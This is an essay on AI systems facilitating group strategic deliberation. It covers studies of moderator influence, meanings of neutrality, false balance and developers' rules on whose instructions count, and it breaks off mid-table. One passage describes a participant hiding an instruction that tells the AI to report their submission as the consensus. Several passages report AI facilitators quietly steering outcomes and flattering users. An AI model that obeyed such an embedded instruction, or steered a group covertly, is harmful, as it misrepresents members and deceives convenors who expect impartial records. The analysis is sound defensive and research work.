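# How an AI system should facilitate a group's strategic deliberation

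## What a facilitator does and how far one can sway a group

A facilitator is a person or system that runs a discussion but has no vote on its outcome. Human facilitators, also called moderators or discussion leaders, have long worked with citizens' juries, peace talks, public budget meetings and company boards. Since the arrival of large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, AI systems have taken on parts of this work. They summarise what members wrote or said, sort it into themes, set out options and prompt the next speaker.

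A facilitator matters a good deal in strategic deliberation, where a group with differing interests and partial information decides what to pursue and with what resources. Examples include a board setting next year's budget and a coalition of agencies choosing a joint campaign. The members want different things, so a facilitator can't simply help them towards the right answer. Each member also knows only part of what bears on the choice, so the decision depends on which facts and opinions reach the others, and the facilitator largely controls that.

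Mediators, advisers and decision-makers do different jobs. A mediator helps the parties to a dispute find terms they will all accept, and often carries proposals between them. An adviser gives an opinion on the substance. A decision-maker votes or has the last word. The convenor, the person or body that sets up the deliberation and appoints or configures the facilitator, is often a decision-maker too. A facilitator can easily slip into one of these roles, particularly if it is software. An assistant that has just summarised the options becomes an adviser if a participant (a member of the deliberating group) asks which is best and it answers.

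Practitioners don't agree on a definition either. For *Facilitation in the AI Era*, Beacock and Saltz (2025) interviewed 22 professional facilitators on six continents for Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google. Some saw themselves as the pilot of a conversation and others as a referee who enforces rules, but they agreed that designing the process is most of the work and that much of it happens before anyone enters the room. The design depends on whether the aim is to change the participants and their relationships, to gather ideas, or to reach a decision. Strategic deliberation has to end in a decision but usually requires gathering ideas first, and a habit that helps at one stage can hurt at another. For example, facilitators often rely on people letting go of earlier concerns as a discussion moves on, and Beacock and Saltz warn that an AI system with perfect recall could keep returning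 a group to specific disagreements.

### The steps of the work

Suppose a charity's 12-member board can fund only one of three projects. Option A is to open a new site, B is to raise staff pay, and C is to build a reserve. The members rank them as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A (new site) | B (staff pay) | C (reserve) |
| 4 | B (staff pay) | C (reserve) | A (new site) |
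| 3 | C (reserve) | A (new site) | B (staff pay) |

A has the most first choices but is far from a majority. Suppose the board appoints a facilitator, human or AI, to guide it to a decision.

The facilitator first gathers views, and the wording of the question already matters, since asking "Where should the new site go?" assumes option A. Next the facilitator summarises, turning twelve statements into perhaps a page. Clustering means grouping statements or participants that seem alike. One member may want higher pay because staff are leaving and another because the present pay is unfair, and the facilitator has to decide whether to count these as the same view. Ranking means combining the members' preferences into an order, and also setting the order in which the board takes up the options. With the rankings above, the order of the votes alone can decide the winner. Guiding the discussion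 means choosing who speaks next, what to ask them and when to move on. Finally, the facilitator may draft a text for the group, which the members then endorse or reject.

Human facilitators of online discussion describe much the same work. *The Magic Sauce* is an interview study of the moderators of RegulationRoom, a website for public comment on policy. The moderators put most of their effort into managing the stream of comments and interacting with the comments and their writers.

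Mistakes in the early steps carry forward. If the summary drops the point about staff leaving, it won't appear in the clusters, and the board will rank B without considering it. Fidelity is how accurately the facilitator's outputs convey the content, strength and spread of what participants said. Steering is when the facilitator moves the group's decision in a particular direction, whether or not anyone intended it. Low fidelity can steer a group, but a facilitator who records every word correctly can also steer it by arguing for one side.

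### Three settings for an AI facilitator

One setting for facilitation is a group chat with a shared AI assistant. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Tag, a version of its Claude model that joins channels in Slack, a workplace messaging program. Anyone in a channel can call on it, and it remembers what it judges relevant from the channels it is in, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026). *Bringing Claude Tag into Slack is about making AI multiplayer* (Hale, 2026) reports that it can also summarise chats and set reminders without being asked. Anthropic sells it as a colleague for delegated tasks, but a board that asks it "where have we got to?" is using it as a facilitator. Cat Wu, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that everyone in the channel can see Claude Tag at work and jump in. This is a safeguard, since a member whose point is missing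 from a summary can say so in front of the others. But when one member requests a summary, the wording of that request shapes what the other members read.

In another setting, each member has a private assistant. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Cartographer, a tool from the organisation Plural Reality that asks participants structured questions before they meet, prompting them to spell out their values and bringing up tensions in their reasoning. Chwalisz and colleagues approve of tools that exercise a person's ability to deliberate and distrust those that replace it, such as a chatbot that infers someone's position from demographic data or drafts their contribution. Privacy lets a junior member try out a doubt about the new site without the chair hearing it. But if the assistant's questions all favour the reserve, no member can notice,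 because each sees only one conversation.

The remaining setting is a platform that collects written views over days or weeks. A well-known example is Polis, an open-source system that the Taiwanese civic project vTaiwan has used for public consultations. Participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on the statements of others, and the software groups people who vote similarly. Thousands can take part, and they don't have to be present at the same time. But few will read everything, so most know the whole group's opinion only through the platform's account of it.

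### Moderators with a side to push

Research on how much human facilitators can move a decision is older than the experiments with AI facilitators, which later sections cover. The human research includes a rare experiment in which the vote was binding.

Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, ran their study in an introductory politics course at Yale in 2007. The 107 students, who didn't know they were in a study, were to decide the course requirements by majority vote. The first vote was on whether to write three short papers or one short and one long paper. The second was on whether to take a single cumulative final exam or a midterm and a non-cumulative final. The students sat in 24 groups of four to six, discussed each question for 15 minutes and then voted by secret ballot.

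Each group had a graduate student as moderator, and Spada and Vreeland randomly assigned the moderators to stay neutral or to back one of the options. Those with a side to back read out three short statements, at the start, the midpoint and the end. A moderator in favour of the long paper, for instance, pointed out that three papers need three ideas, and that ideas are the hardest part. They could also nod or shake their heads as students spoke, and that was all. Neutral moderators read procedural remarks that expressed no opinion. (According to the article they spoke at the same three points, but the script in its appendix has nothing for them to say at the midpoint, so the groups with a partisan moderator may simply have heard more from theirs.)

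| Vote | Moderator | Students | Voted for the less popular option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Neutral | 41 | 17% |
| Papers | Backed the popular option | 34 | 3% |
| Papers | Backed the less popular option | 32 | 37.5% |
| Exams | Neutral | 49 | 6% |
| Exams | Backed the popular option | 31 | 0% |
| Exams | Backed the less popular option | 27 | 18.5% |

In the first vote, moderators who backed the popular option, three short papers, raised its support from 83 to 97 percent. Moderators who backed the long paper raised its support from 17 to 37.5 percent. In the exam vote, moderators who argued for the unpopular cumulative final cut support for the popular alternative by about 20 percentage points, partly because two students ended up undecided. Those who argued for the popular alternative made no detectable difference. Spada and Vreeland put more weight on the first vote because the first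 discussion could have influenced the second.

The nearer a group already is to unanimity, the less visible effect a push towards the majority's option can have on the vote, which is known as a ceiling effect. In the first vote, 83 percent already chose the three short papers with neutral moderators, so moderators pushing for that option could add at most 17 points, and they added 14. The vote therefore doesn't show that pushing towards the minority's option works better than pushing towards the majority's. In the exam vote, moderators could add at most 6 points, so a null result there means very little.

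The estimates are also rough. Spada and Vreeland's 95 percent confidence intervals for the two shifts in the first vote both begin just above zero and run up to 28 and 41 points. The effect of backing the less popular option held up in every statistical model they tried, but the effect of backing the popular one faded once they controlled for students' earlier preferences. The students' votes probably weren't independent, since they had argued with each other for a quarter of an hour, and each partisan arm contained only seven or eight groups, so I would widen the intervals further.

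The experiment also can't show whether the moderators' arguments or their stated preferences swayed the students. Every partisan moderator gave a reason along with a visible preference, and no group had a moderator who only named a favourite or who offered the same reasons without taking a side. The students may have followed the arguments, or they may have deferred to a graduate student who seemed knowledgeable. If they deferred, a rule against an AI facilitator stating preferences would remove most of the danger, but if the arguments persuaded them, a facilitator that followed the rule would still shift votes by supplying better arguments for the new site than for the reserve. Spada and Vreeland cite a later laboratory experiment by Park in which moderators with more apparent expertise had more influence, so deference probably explains some of the effect.

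Spada and Vreeland also randomly assigned some groups a rule that everyone must have the chance to speak before anyone spoke twice. In the first vote, the rule raised support for the less popular option by about 17 points, whatever the moderator's stance. It had no significant effect in the second vote, perhaps because there were too few dissenters for it to help. If the first result is right, a formally neutral rule moved votes about as much as a moderator who favoured one side.

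None of this changed what the class decided, because the moderators pushed in both directions and the majorities were large. The charity board is more closely divided. A shift of 14 to 20 points would amount to about two of its twelve members, and if the board simply counts first choices, a single member moving from A to B would turn a 5–4 lead for the new site into a 5–4 lead for staff pay. Percentages from undergraduates won't carry over exactly to a board. Spada and Vreeland suspect that their figures understate the influence of moderators elsewhere, because their own moderators felt paralysed by the script. At budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, Spada had watched moderators warn participants that critics of the city government would get no money for their projects.

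### A national forum in São Tomé and Príncipe

Evidence from outside the classroom comes from a nationwide series of public meetings on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off central Africa. Civil society figures and public officials were randomly assigned to lead the meetings. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, could therefore compare the conclusions of meetings under different leaders. On many of the questions, the leader's identity accounted for over a third of the variation in what the meetings concluded.

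A share of variation is hard to picture, and Humphreys and colleagues offer a simple model to interpret it. Suppose that a group left to itself would choose some option with probability $q$, that a share $\alpha$ of leaders favour that option, and that a leader who dislikes the group's choice manages to overturn it with probability $\beta$. Groups whose leader favours the option then choose it with probability $q + (1-q)\beta$, and groups whose leader opposes it with probability $q(1-\beta)$. The gap between these is exactly $\beta$, and the share of variation due to leaders works out as

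$$R^2 = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\beta^2}{p(1-p)}, \qquad p = (1-\beta)q + \alpha\beta,$$

where $p$ is how often groups choose the option overall. $R^2$ can never be larger than $\beta$, so a third of the variation means that leaders could overturn an unwelcome choice at least a third of the time. If groups and leaders both split evenly ($q = \alpha = 1/2$), the formula reduces to $R^2 = \beta^2$, and a third of the variation corresponds to a success rate of about 58 percent.

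It is less clear how the leaders did it. They may have persuaded people, or people may have kept quiet in front of them. The leaders also reported their meetings' conclusions, so some may have written down something other than what the group thought. Humphreys and colleagues acknowledge that they could not always tell these explanations apart, and suggest that future experiments separate moderating from reporting. An AI system that both guides a discussion and writes it up combines the two roles in the same way. The forum also had no comparable groups doing the same task without a facilitator, so the study can show that it mattered which leader a meeting got, but not what effect having a leader had.

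In a national experiment in Tanzania, by contrast, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues found no evidence that facilitators changed participants' opinions, although those opinions did change. They had invited a representative sample of voters to deliberate in small groups, with experts available, on how to use the country's new natural gas revenues. One of the researchers, James Fishkin, devised the Deliberative Poll, a format in which professional moderators are told to stay neutral. If the Tanzanian facilitators had similar instructions, the two results are compatible, because the leaders who swayed their meetings had standing and opinions of their own, while the facilitators kept their opinions to themselves. An earlier experiment by Farrar and colleagues, which Spada and Vreeland review, fits this explanation. Its moderators expressed no views, and participants ended up with much the same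 policy opinions whether the moderator was active or passive.

### What neutral moderators add

Groups seem to lose something when they avoid a facilitator's influence by doing without one. Spada and Vreeland describe a study by Pierce, Neeley and Budziak in which neutral moderators made participants see the procedure as fairer. Fulwider randomly assigned groups to have a moderator or not, and participants with a moderator were more likely to change their minds.

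A small comparison from the Research Institute for Sustainability (RIFS) in Potsdam (2024) included one group that worked from written instructions alone and two that had facilitators with different methods. The unfacilitated group produced the most output, but its members interrupted each other the most and were the least satisfied with the outcome. They also found it easiest to get their ideas in, though by a small margin. The facilitated groups made fewer recommendations, apparently because the facilitators helped them set priorities and merge ideas. Each method was tried with only one group, so any of these differences could be due to the particular participants. The pattern is still believable, but the merging and pruning that left people more satisfied can also remove views that few participants hold.

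Laboratory groups without moderators tend to become more extreme as they talk, whereas participants in Deliberative Polls, which have moderators, do not. Spada and Vreeland suggest that the moderators may be the reason, since people with long training in conflict resolution may prefer consensus and nudge groups towards it without meaning to. Many convenors would welcome that effect, but it is still a form of steering, and a board that needs to face a real disagreement about its reserves may be worse off for it.

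For convenors who do appoint a facilitator, Spada and Vreeland recommend warning participants that moderators can influence them, finding out the moderators' preferences in advance, and pairing moderators with opposing views where the stakes are high. They also recommend assigning moderators at random, so that their biases may cancel out across many groups. Random assignment works poorly for AI because groups that use the same model with the same instructions all get the same leaning. The São Tomé method would also miss this leaning. If every leader favours the same option, $\alpha$ equals 1 and $R^2$ falls to zero however large $\beta$ is, so a comparison between groups would find no facilitator effect, even if the model were overturning half of their decisions. Detecting that influence requires a comparison with groups that use a different model or none.

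## What neutrality can mean for a facilitator

Testing for steering by comparing facilitated groups with unfacilitated ones assumes that the neutral decision is the one a group would have reached alone. People who want a neutral facilitator often mean something different, and may want it to keep its opinions to itself, treat all members alike, or give each camp its fair share of the summary. A facilitator can do one of these and fail at another in the same meeting, so a convenor who asks only for "neutrality" hasn't given a usable instruction.

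### Five meanings

Content neutrality means taking no side on which option the group should choose. With the 12-member charity board, the facilitator would not recommend the new site, the pay rise or the reserve, or praise a member for preferring one of them. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) sets broader rules for its AI guide, which may not argue for or against a policy, call one position more reasonable, invent counterarguments merely to challenge someone, or try to make a participant less extreme. The last rule matters because a facilitator can steer a group towards a compromise as easily as towards a side. The next section covers comparable rules that AI developers set for their own models.

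Mediators have long disagreed about whether content neutrality is desirable. In 1981 Lawrence Susskind argued that a mediator is responsible for seeing that the outcome is fair, stable and good for society. Joseph Stulberg replied that mediators have no such responsibility, and that trying to secure a good outcome would undercut what mediation offers. Mayer's *What We Talk About When We Talk About Neutrality* (2012) describes a panel thirty years later at which both men largely kept their positions. Mayer thinks framing the debate this way exaggerates a mediator's power to guarantee a good outcome or prevent a bad one.

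Process neutrality means applying the same rules for speaking, recording and weighing to every participant and view. The board's facilitator would ask all twelve members the same opening question, give each the same amount of time and use one standard for what goes into the record.

Proportional representation means giving each view space in proportion to the number of people who hold it. In a 600-word summary of the board's first choices, the new site would get 250 words, staff pay 200 and the reserve 150. Larger groups also need a cut-off, because a summary of every position would be too long to read. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests proportionally representative clustering. If a group has $n$ members and the summary has room for $k$ positions, any set of at least $n/k$ members with similar views is guaranteed a place. With three positions,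 the board's threshold is $12/3 = 4$, so the four members who favour staff pay are guaranteed a place, but the three who favour the reserve are not. With room for four positions, the threshold falls to three and the reserve is guaranteed a place too. Whoever sets the length of the summary therefore partly decides which views are included.

Symmetry means that swapping who holds which view changes only the labels. If the chair and the newest member exchanged opinions, the summary should read the same with their names exchanged. If five members had put the reserve first and three the new site, instead of the reverse, the reserve should get exactly the treatment the new site gets now. Symmetry is stricter than process neutrality. A facilitator might record every argument that comes with a cost estimate. That rule is the same for everyone, but if only the treasurer has the figures, the treasurer's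 favourite option gets a fuller record and would lose that advantage if the treasurer changed sides.

Baseline neutrality means that facilitation does not change the outcome the group would have reached without it. If the board would have chosen the new site on its own, it should also choose that site with a facilitator. This standard is hard to apply because nobody can observe what the same twelve people would have decided alone. The board may not have a single unaided outcome, since the result could depend on the order in which the chair called the votes.

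### Where the meanings conflict

When the camps differ in size, a facilitator can't give every view equal space and also give each view space in proportion to the number of people who hold it. The facilitator could divide the board's 600-word summary either way.

| | New site (5 members) | Staff pay (4 members) | Reserve (3 members) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 200 words | 200 words | 200 words |
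| Equal space, per supporter | 40 words | 50 words | 67 words |
| Proportional space | 250 words | 200 words | 150 words |
| Proportional space, per supporter | 50 words | 50 words | 50 words |

Giving each side equal space suits a board that is still learning about its options, because the case for a reserve takes as long to explain however many people support it. But it misleads a board that takes length as a sign of support. Stray and colleagues, whose own standard treats opposing sides equally, accept that this gives the smaller side more than its share, and they consider that a merit because minorities tend to have less power. That may often be true of citizens discussing public policy, but the three board members who want a reserve might include the chair and the treasurer, and so might not lack power.

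A facilitator who helps quiet members is not treating everyone equally. In Douglas's *Neutrality in Mediation* (2008), ten mediators at a centre in Brisbane explained how they handle this. One described a session in which a party had 80 percent of the airtime, and the mediator worked over a couple of hours to raise the other party's share. Another paraphrased more for the less articulate party. If these mediators had treated both parties identically, the more confident one would have kept the advantage. Douglas quotes the mediation scholars Sara Cobb and Janet Rifkin, who describe a process in which "bias is used to create symmetry".

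A conditional rule removes part of this conflict. A facilitator that invites people to speak whenever they have spoken for less than half the average time applies one rule to all twelve members, even if only two are ever invited. But the rule doesn't give everyone the same amount of help, which is what some members mean by equal treatment.

A facilitator can also favour no option and still treat the options unequally. *Liberal Neutrality* (Patten, 2012) makes a similar point about governments. A state might establish the majority's religion only to strengthen its own authority, without taking a view on which religion is true. It would then be treating religions unequally despite its neutral intentions towards them. Similarly, a facilitator might list the new site first in every summary because it has the most supporters and discussing it first makes meetings run faster.

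Symmetry can even make a fair ranking impossible. Suppose one supporter of the new site adopted the reserve camp's ranking, so that four members backed each of the board's three rankings. Each option would then beat one rival 8 to 4 and lose to the other 8 to 4, and nothing in the ballots would distinguish the options. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves that in such cases a rule can produce a strict order only by using something outside the ballots, such as a lottery or alphabetical order. A 13-member board choosing among two or three options would avoid the problem if everyone submitted a full ranking, because 13 is not divisible by two or three. An AI facilitator will usually produce a ranking when someone asks for one, so its output should mark which parts of the order come from a tie-break rather than the ballots.

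A more serious fault of baseline neutrality is that it preserves the group's mistakes. If two members know that the new site's landlord plans to sell the building and neither mentions it, an unaided board may choose the site without the others knowing. A facilitator committed to leaving the outcome alone could not help bring that fact out. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 414 participants in which groups with an AI facilitator working at the level of the whole group were best at bringing out information about the correct candidate. In half of those groups, two or three participants had access to all of that candidate's exceptional attributes. Under baseline neutrality, any better decision that followed would count as a failure of the facilitator, though few boards would object to it.

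### The argument that neutrality is impossible

These conflicts show that no facilitator can always be neutral in all five senses. Many practitioners and theorists deny that a facilitator can be neutral at all. A facilitator has to choose which question to ask, whom to call on, and what to leave out. Each choice helps some views more than a different choice would have, and nobody can justify one choice over another without appealing to some value, such as equal voice or saving time.

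Mayer applies this even to small acts. A mediator who avoids eye contact with one party, or spends longer on the subject that matters to the other, promotes somebody's interests. If a dominant party intimidates a weaker one, the mediator disadvantages the dominant party by stopping it and the weaker party by letting it continue. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) adds that taking no action favours whichever side is already stronger, and that the middle of the political spectrum is itself a position. The facilitator Lindsay Humber keeps personal opinions on content out of the discussion but writes, in *The myth of neutrality* (2025), of being "never neutral on process", because process determines who speaks and whose perspectives shape the outcome.

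Writers on deliberative democracy make the same case about AI summaries. Beth Simone Noveck, in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026), argues that every act of compression determines what becomes visible to an institution and what disappears. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that an AI system for deliberation must be committed to values such as equal voice, mutual respect and reasoned justification. These values may clash with what users reward, since people often prefer validation and like to avoid conflict.

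The point about selection is correct, and it rules out baseline neutrality. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), the researchers limited an AI facilitator to a process role and had it avoid direct recommendations, but it still influenced what information entered the discussion. John Rawls reached a similar conclusion about the state. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that he considered neutrality of effect "undoubtedly impossible".

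But a facilitator can affect the outcome without taking a side. It can decline to recommend the new site and apply one speaking rule to everyone, even though both choices have consequences. These forms of neutrality are attainable, though the argument is right that they don't guarantee a neutral result.

The point about values is also correct, but it is a weaker objection than it seems. Patten calls neutrality a "downstream" value, meaning that it rests on other values, which need not be neutral. A country that stays neutral in a dispute between two others just to keep the friendship of a third is still neutral. Patten thinks the state should be neutral because people should have a fair opportunity to determine their own lives. This reason has weight but can give way to stronger ones. A facilitator's neutrality can likewise rest on the value of members deciding for themselves. That value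 also limits the neutrality, so a member who shouts others down can't claim neutral treatment for the shouting. Involve, a British public participation organisation, takes a similar view in its training materials, treating impartiality as compatible with caring about participants and with not staying neutral towards damaging communication.

The argument is strongest against a facilitator who presents a chosen process as value-free. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) lists this value-laden "neutrality" among the known failures of AI facilitators, alongside overconfidence and sycophancy.

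### Impartiality as a matter of degree

Most defenders of neutrality no longer claim that anyone achieves it completely. Fisher and colleagues accept that full political neutrality cannot be achieved, but cite the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They describe eight ways to approximate it, including declining to answer, presenting every reasonable viewpoint and labelling an answer's bias. Each has a drawback. For example, a facilitator that declined to summarise a heated meeting would avoid misstating anyone's view, but the board would probably rely on the account of whoever spoke most.

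Mayer likewise treats neutrality as an aspiration, which mediators should support by being open about their connections and deliberate in how they use their power. But aspiration alone is too weak. Mulcahy (2001), in *The possibilities and desirability of mediator neutrality*, had already objected that stressing the aspiration encourages people to ignore the possibility that the standard itself worsens existing inequalities.

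Calling something "more neutral" also requires a scale, and each of the five meanings has a different one. Changing the board's summary from 200 words per option to 250, 200 and 150 makes it more proportional but less equal, so whether it is more neutral depends on which meaning is used.

Stray and colleagues propose a scale based on approval. Let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the average approval that a response $y$ receives from the two sides of a dispute. Among the responses that can't gain approval from one side without losing some from the other, a set they call $\mathcal{P}$, the most neutral is the one with the smallest gap:

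$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|.$$

Restricting the choice to $\mathcal{P}$ rules out an answer that both sides dislike equally when a better one is available. Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 people in the United States to rate AI responses on 20 contested issues, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. A response with one short paragraph for each side averaged 0.68 from the more conservative side and 0.69 from the more liberal side. The default answers from OpenAI's GPT model averaged 0.60 from the more conservative side and 0.72 from the more liberal one. People gave about 0.75 to a response that argued only for their own side, so balance lowered approval only slightly on average. But on abortion it lowered approval among conservatives by 26 percent, apparently because some people object to seeing the other side included at all.

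A board could use the same test by asking the supporters of each option to rate a draft summary. A large gap between their ratings would be a useful warning, but a small one wouldn't prove that the facilitator hadn't influenced the decision. Mayer notes that people who dislike an outcome readily conclude that the process was unfair. People who like an outcome can likewise conclude that the process was fair. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) reviews recent studies of live AI facilitation and reports that participants widely preferred having the facilitator even as it quietly steered outcomes. It gave them an "illusion of inclusion" without making participation more equal.

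Inspection and correction are meant to address this gap. Noveck wants AI-assisted listening to preserve disagreement, let readers trace each finding back to the evidence, and let the people represented contest it. A member who can click from "some concern about staffing" to the original statement, that three nurses had resigned, can see the difference and object.

Letting people correct a draft introduces its own bias, because some people object more than others. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements on a group's behalf. Its first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers. After participants criticised the drafts, the revised statements gave minorities more than their share, which may be a good result. One likely reason is that people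 who are satisfied with a draft have less to criticise. On the board, correction could also give some members too little weight, since a member too shy to speak in the meeting may be too shy to dispute the minutes. It would help to ask each member separately whether the draft states their view correctly. Members also need access to each other's original statements, because they can't correct an omission they don't know about.

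### Facts and false balance

False balance means presenting an established finding and its rejection as similarly credible. Fisher and colleagues count it among the risks of treating every viewpoint equally. Suppose a supporter of the new site tells the board that the rent is £40,000 a year, but the landlord's written offer, which every member has, lists it as £60,000. A summary reporting that "members disagree about the rent" would be false balance.

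Correcting the figure may reduce votes for the new site, but it doesn't breach content neutrality, because the facilitator has taken no side on whether the site is worth £60,000. It would breach baseline neutrality if the board would have missed the error without help. Stray and colleagues point out that an AI system that never changed anyone's political views would have to hide the facts most likely to change them.

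A facilitator can still steer with true statements if it checks some claims but not others. If it verifies the rent but not the pay camp's figure for staff turnover, each correction is accurate but the total effect favours staff pay. The facilitator should therefore check claims about all three options to the same standard. Even a bare fact can seem like an endorsement. Fisher and colleagues give the example of answering a question about how much of a budget should go to schools with the current share, 30 percent. The facilitator should also put each correction, with its source, beside the original statement, so that the record still shows what the member said. If five members relied on the wrong rent, the summary should report that too, as a fact about the board and not as evidence about the rent.

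Current models may be less prone to false balance than people feared. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution, and found that they did not shift towards false balance when users expressed scepticism. But those topics have a well-documented scientific consensus, so the result is weak evidence about whether an assistant will contradict a finance director over a lease.

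Few disputes are as simple as the one about the rent. Stray and colleagues suspect that most factual disagreements are about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. The claim "The new site will pay for itself in three years" combines a rent that anyone can check, a forecast of demand and a judgement about acceptable risk. A facilitator can correct the rent and ask what assumptions are behind the forecast, but should leave the judgement of risk to the members. A facilitator should take similar care with complaints of false balance. One participant in the approval study rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". The researchers had chosen the issue because it depends on values, so this was a policy opinion, even though it sounded factual.

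### A working standard

The arguments best support a facilitator that takes no side between the options, applies rules that members can read in advance, and corrects checkable errors by the same standard whichever option they help. On a board of twelve, the summary has room for every distinct reason, including one that only a single member gave. The facilitator can report how many members hold each view and use the space to explain the views, which largely removes the conflict between giving them equal space and giving them space in proportion to their support. Before voting, each member should see the draft with links to the original statements and have a chance to correct it privately.

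Symmetry works better as a check on the facilitator than as a rule for reaching decisions. A later section describes tests that swap names and positions. Baseline neutrality is worth keeping only as a measurement. If facilitated groups decide differently from unfacilitated ones, the convenor can ask whether the difference came from new facts or only from the wording and order of the options.

This standard leaves several disputes open. Members may disagree about how much extra help a quiet colleague should get, or whether someone whose job depends on the pay decision should count for more than someone with a mild preference. In a larger group, someone has to decide how many positions the summary can include. Some groups want the facilitator to work towards agreement, while critics of the Habermas Machine object to that aim. The standard also does not settle the disagreement between Susskind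 and Stulberg. One of Douglas's mediators had a client who insisted that she wanted a parenting dispute over. The mediator let her settle on poor terms, without legal advice, and still struggled with having done so.

The convenor can propose answers, but the group should be able to see and challenge them, because the convenor often has a stake in the result. The group should also agree on a tie-break rule before anyone sees the ballots, because afterwards each member will know which rule helps their own option.

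## Whose instructions to follow and when to speak on the substance

A facilitator with clear rules on neutrality will still get requests to bend them, and it needs to know whose requests count. Suppose the charity's chief executive sets up the board's AI facilitator, writes its instructions and pays for it. The twelve members depend on it to represent them accurately. The decision will affect the charity's staff and the residents of its care home, but they aren't in the meeting, and nobody has asked the residents what they want. The chief executive may want the new site, while some members may just want the argument to end.

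The International Association of Facilitators' *Statement of Values & Code of Ethics* (2004) defines human facilitators' clients as both the groups they work with and the people who hire them on a group's behalf (the convenors). The convenor decides where the discussion starts, but if the group wants to go in a direction the convenor didn't intend, the facilitator helps it do so while trying to reconcile the two aims. AI developers instead rank the parties who give a model instructions.

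### How AI developers rank instructions

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives instructions five levels of authority in its October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025). From highest to lowest, they are root rules, which nobody can override; OpenAI's system-level rules; the developer's instructions; the user's instructions; and guidelines, which context alone can override. A developer is anyone who builds an application on the model. A chief executive who configures the facilitator as an application therefore gives instructions that outrank the members', whereas everyone is a user if the board shares an ordinary chat.

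Among instructions at the same level, a later message supersedes an earlier one. That works when one person changes their mind, but it works poorly for a group. If the chair asks for equal space for each option, and a supporter of the new site later asks for a shorter section on the reserve, the supporter's request overrides the chair's if the rule is taken literally. The ranking has no separate level for a chair or a majority of the board.

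A convenor can avoid this by using another of OpenAI's rules, which tells models to treat quoted text as information and ignore any instructions in it unless someone with authority says otherwise. If an application passes members' contributions to the model as quotations, the model should record "leave out the reserve" as a statement rather than obey it. This also protects a written consultation from a participant who hides an instruction to the AI to report their submission as the consensus. But it leaves the convenor with all the authority, so the convenor's instructions should give some back to the group. For example, they could let each member correct their own statement and let the board change the facilitator's rules by a vote.

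OpenAI also piloted a chat shared by several people. According to OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT*, the company taught the model to decide when to respond and when to stay quiet. Each response counted only against the usage limit of the person it answered. The pilot has ended, and according to *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* (2026), nobody has been able to start or join a new group chat since July 9, 2026.

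Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also ranks the parties. Anthropic generally gets the most trust, then operators (those who build products on Claude), then users, though the order isn't strict. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, remarks on the general precedence it gives Anthropic's interests over those of users and operators. The constitution limits this precedence. Claude should weigh harms to Anthropic, but otherwise give the company's interests no special weight in its advice. The constitution is also more explicit about groups. An operator can tell Claude how to prioritise several users, and can give one of them authority over, say, the budget and another over design. That would let a board appoint its chair to manage the agenda without giving the chair control of the record. The constitution doesn't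 settle what Claude should do when members with equal authority disagree.

### What developers' rules say about steering

The October 2025 Model Spec forbids the assistant to steer a user in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", including through selective emphasis or omission. By default, the assistant should also be objective, presenting the strongest arguments for each position and giving each attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. OpenAI doesn't specify whose acceptance counts, which makes this default ambiguous for a facilitator. The reserve, for example, has three supporters on the board, but financial advisers in general might strongly favour it.

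The larger gap concerns the convenor's agenda. Developers can override the objectivity default. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. An explicit developer instruction can override even the default against lying, although this may break OpenAI's usage policies. Developers still cannot have the model tailor political messages to manipulate particular people or demographic groups, but that limit is relevant to public consultations and hardly to a charity's budget.

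Anthropic's constitution is stricter on this point. It compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people across political divides. By default, Claude should offer balanced information and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. Operators can change some of these defaults, but Claude should basically never deceive anyone, including through selective framing. Influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing is a warning sign of manipulation, and secretly steering a board that expects a neutral facilitator would be influence of that kind.

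OpenAI has revised its rules since October 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reprints the company's notices, lists a larger revision on October 29, 2026. That revision grouped the rules under five values: honesty and transparency, care, minimising harm, human agency, and faithfulness to what people intend. It also adjusted some defaults, so convenors should check the current text before relying on any of them.

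Models also don't always follow the rules. In OpenAI's tests, overall compliance with its Model Spec rose from 72 percent for GPT-4o, an older model, to 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A convenor should treat the published rules as targets and test the facilitator on the task it will perform.

### What human professionals promise

Mediators in the United States have more detailed rules than facilitators. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), from the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, shares most principles with the facilitators' code, but the two differ in how much they require.

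| | Facilitators' code | Mediators' standards |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | Stay impartial on content and minimise influence on the outcome | Decline or withdraw if unable to be impartial |
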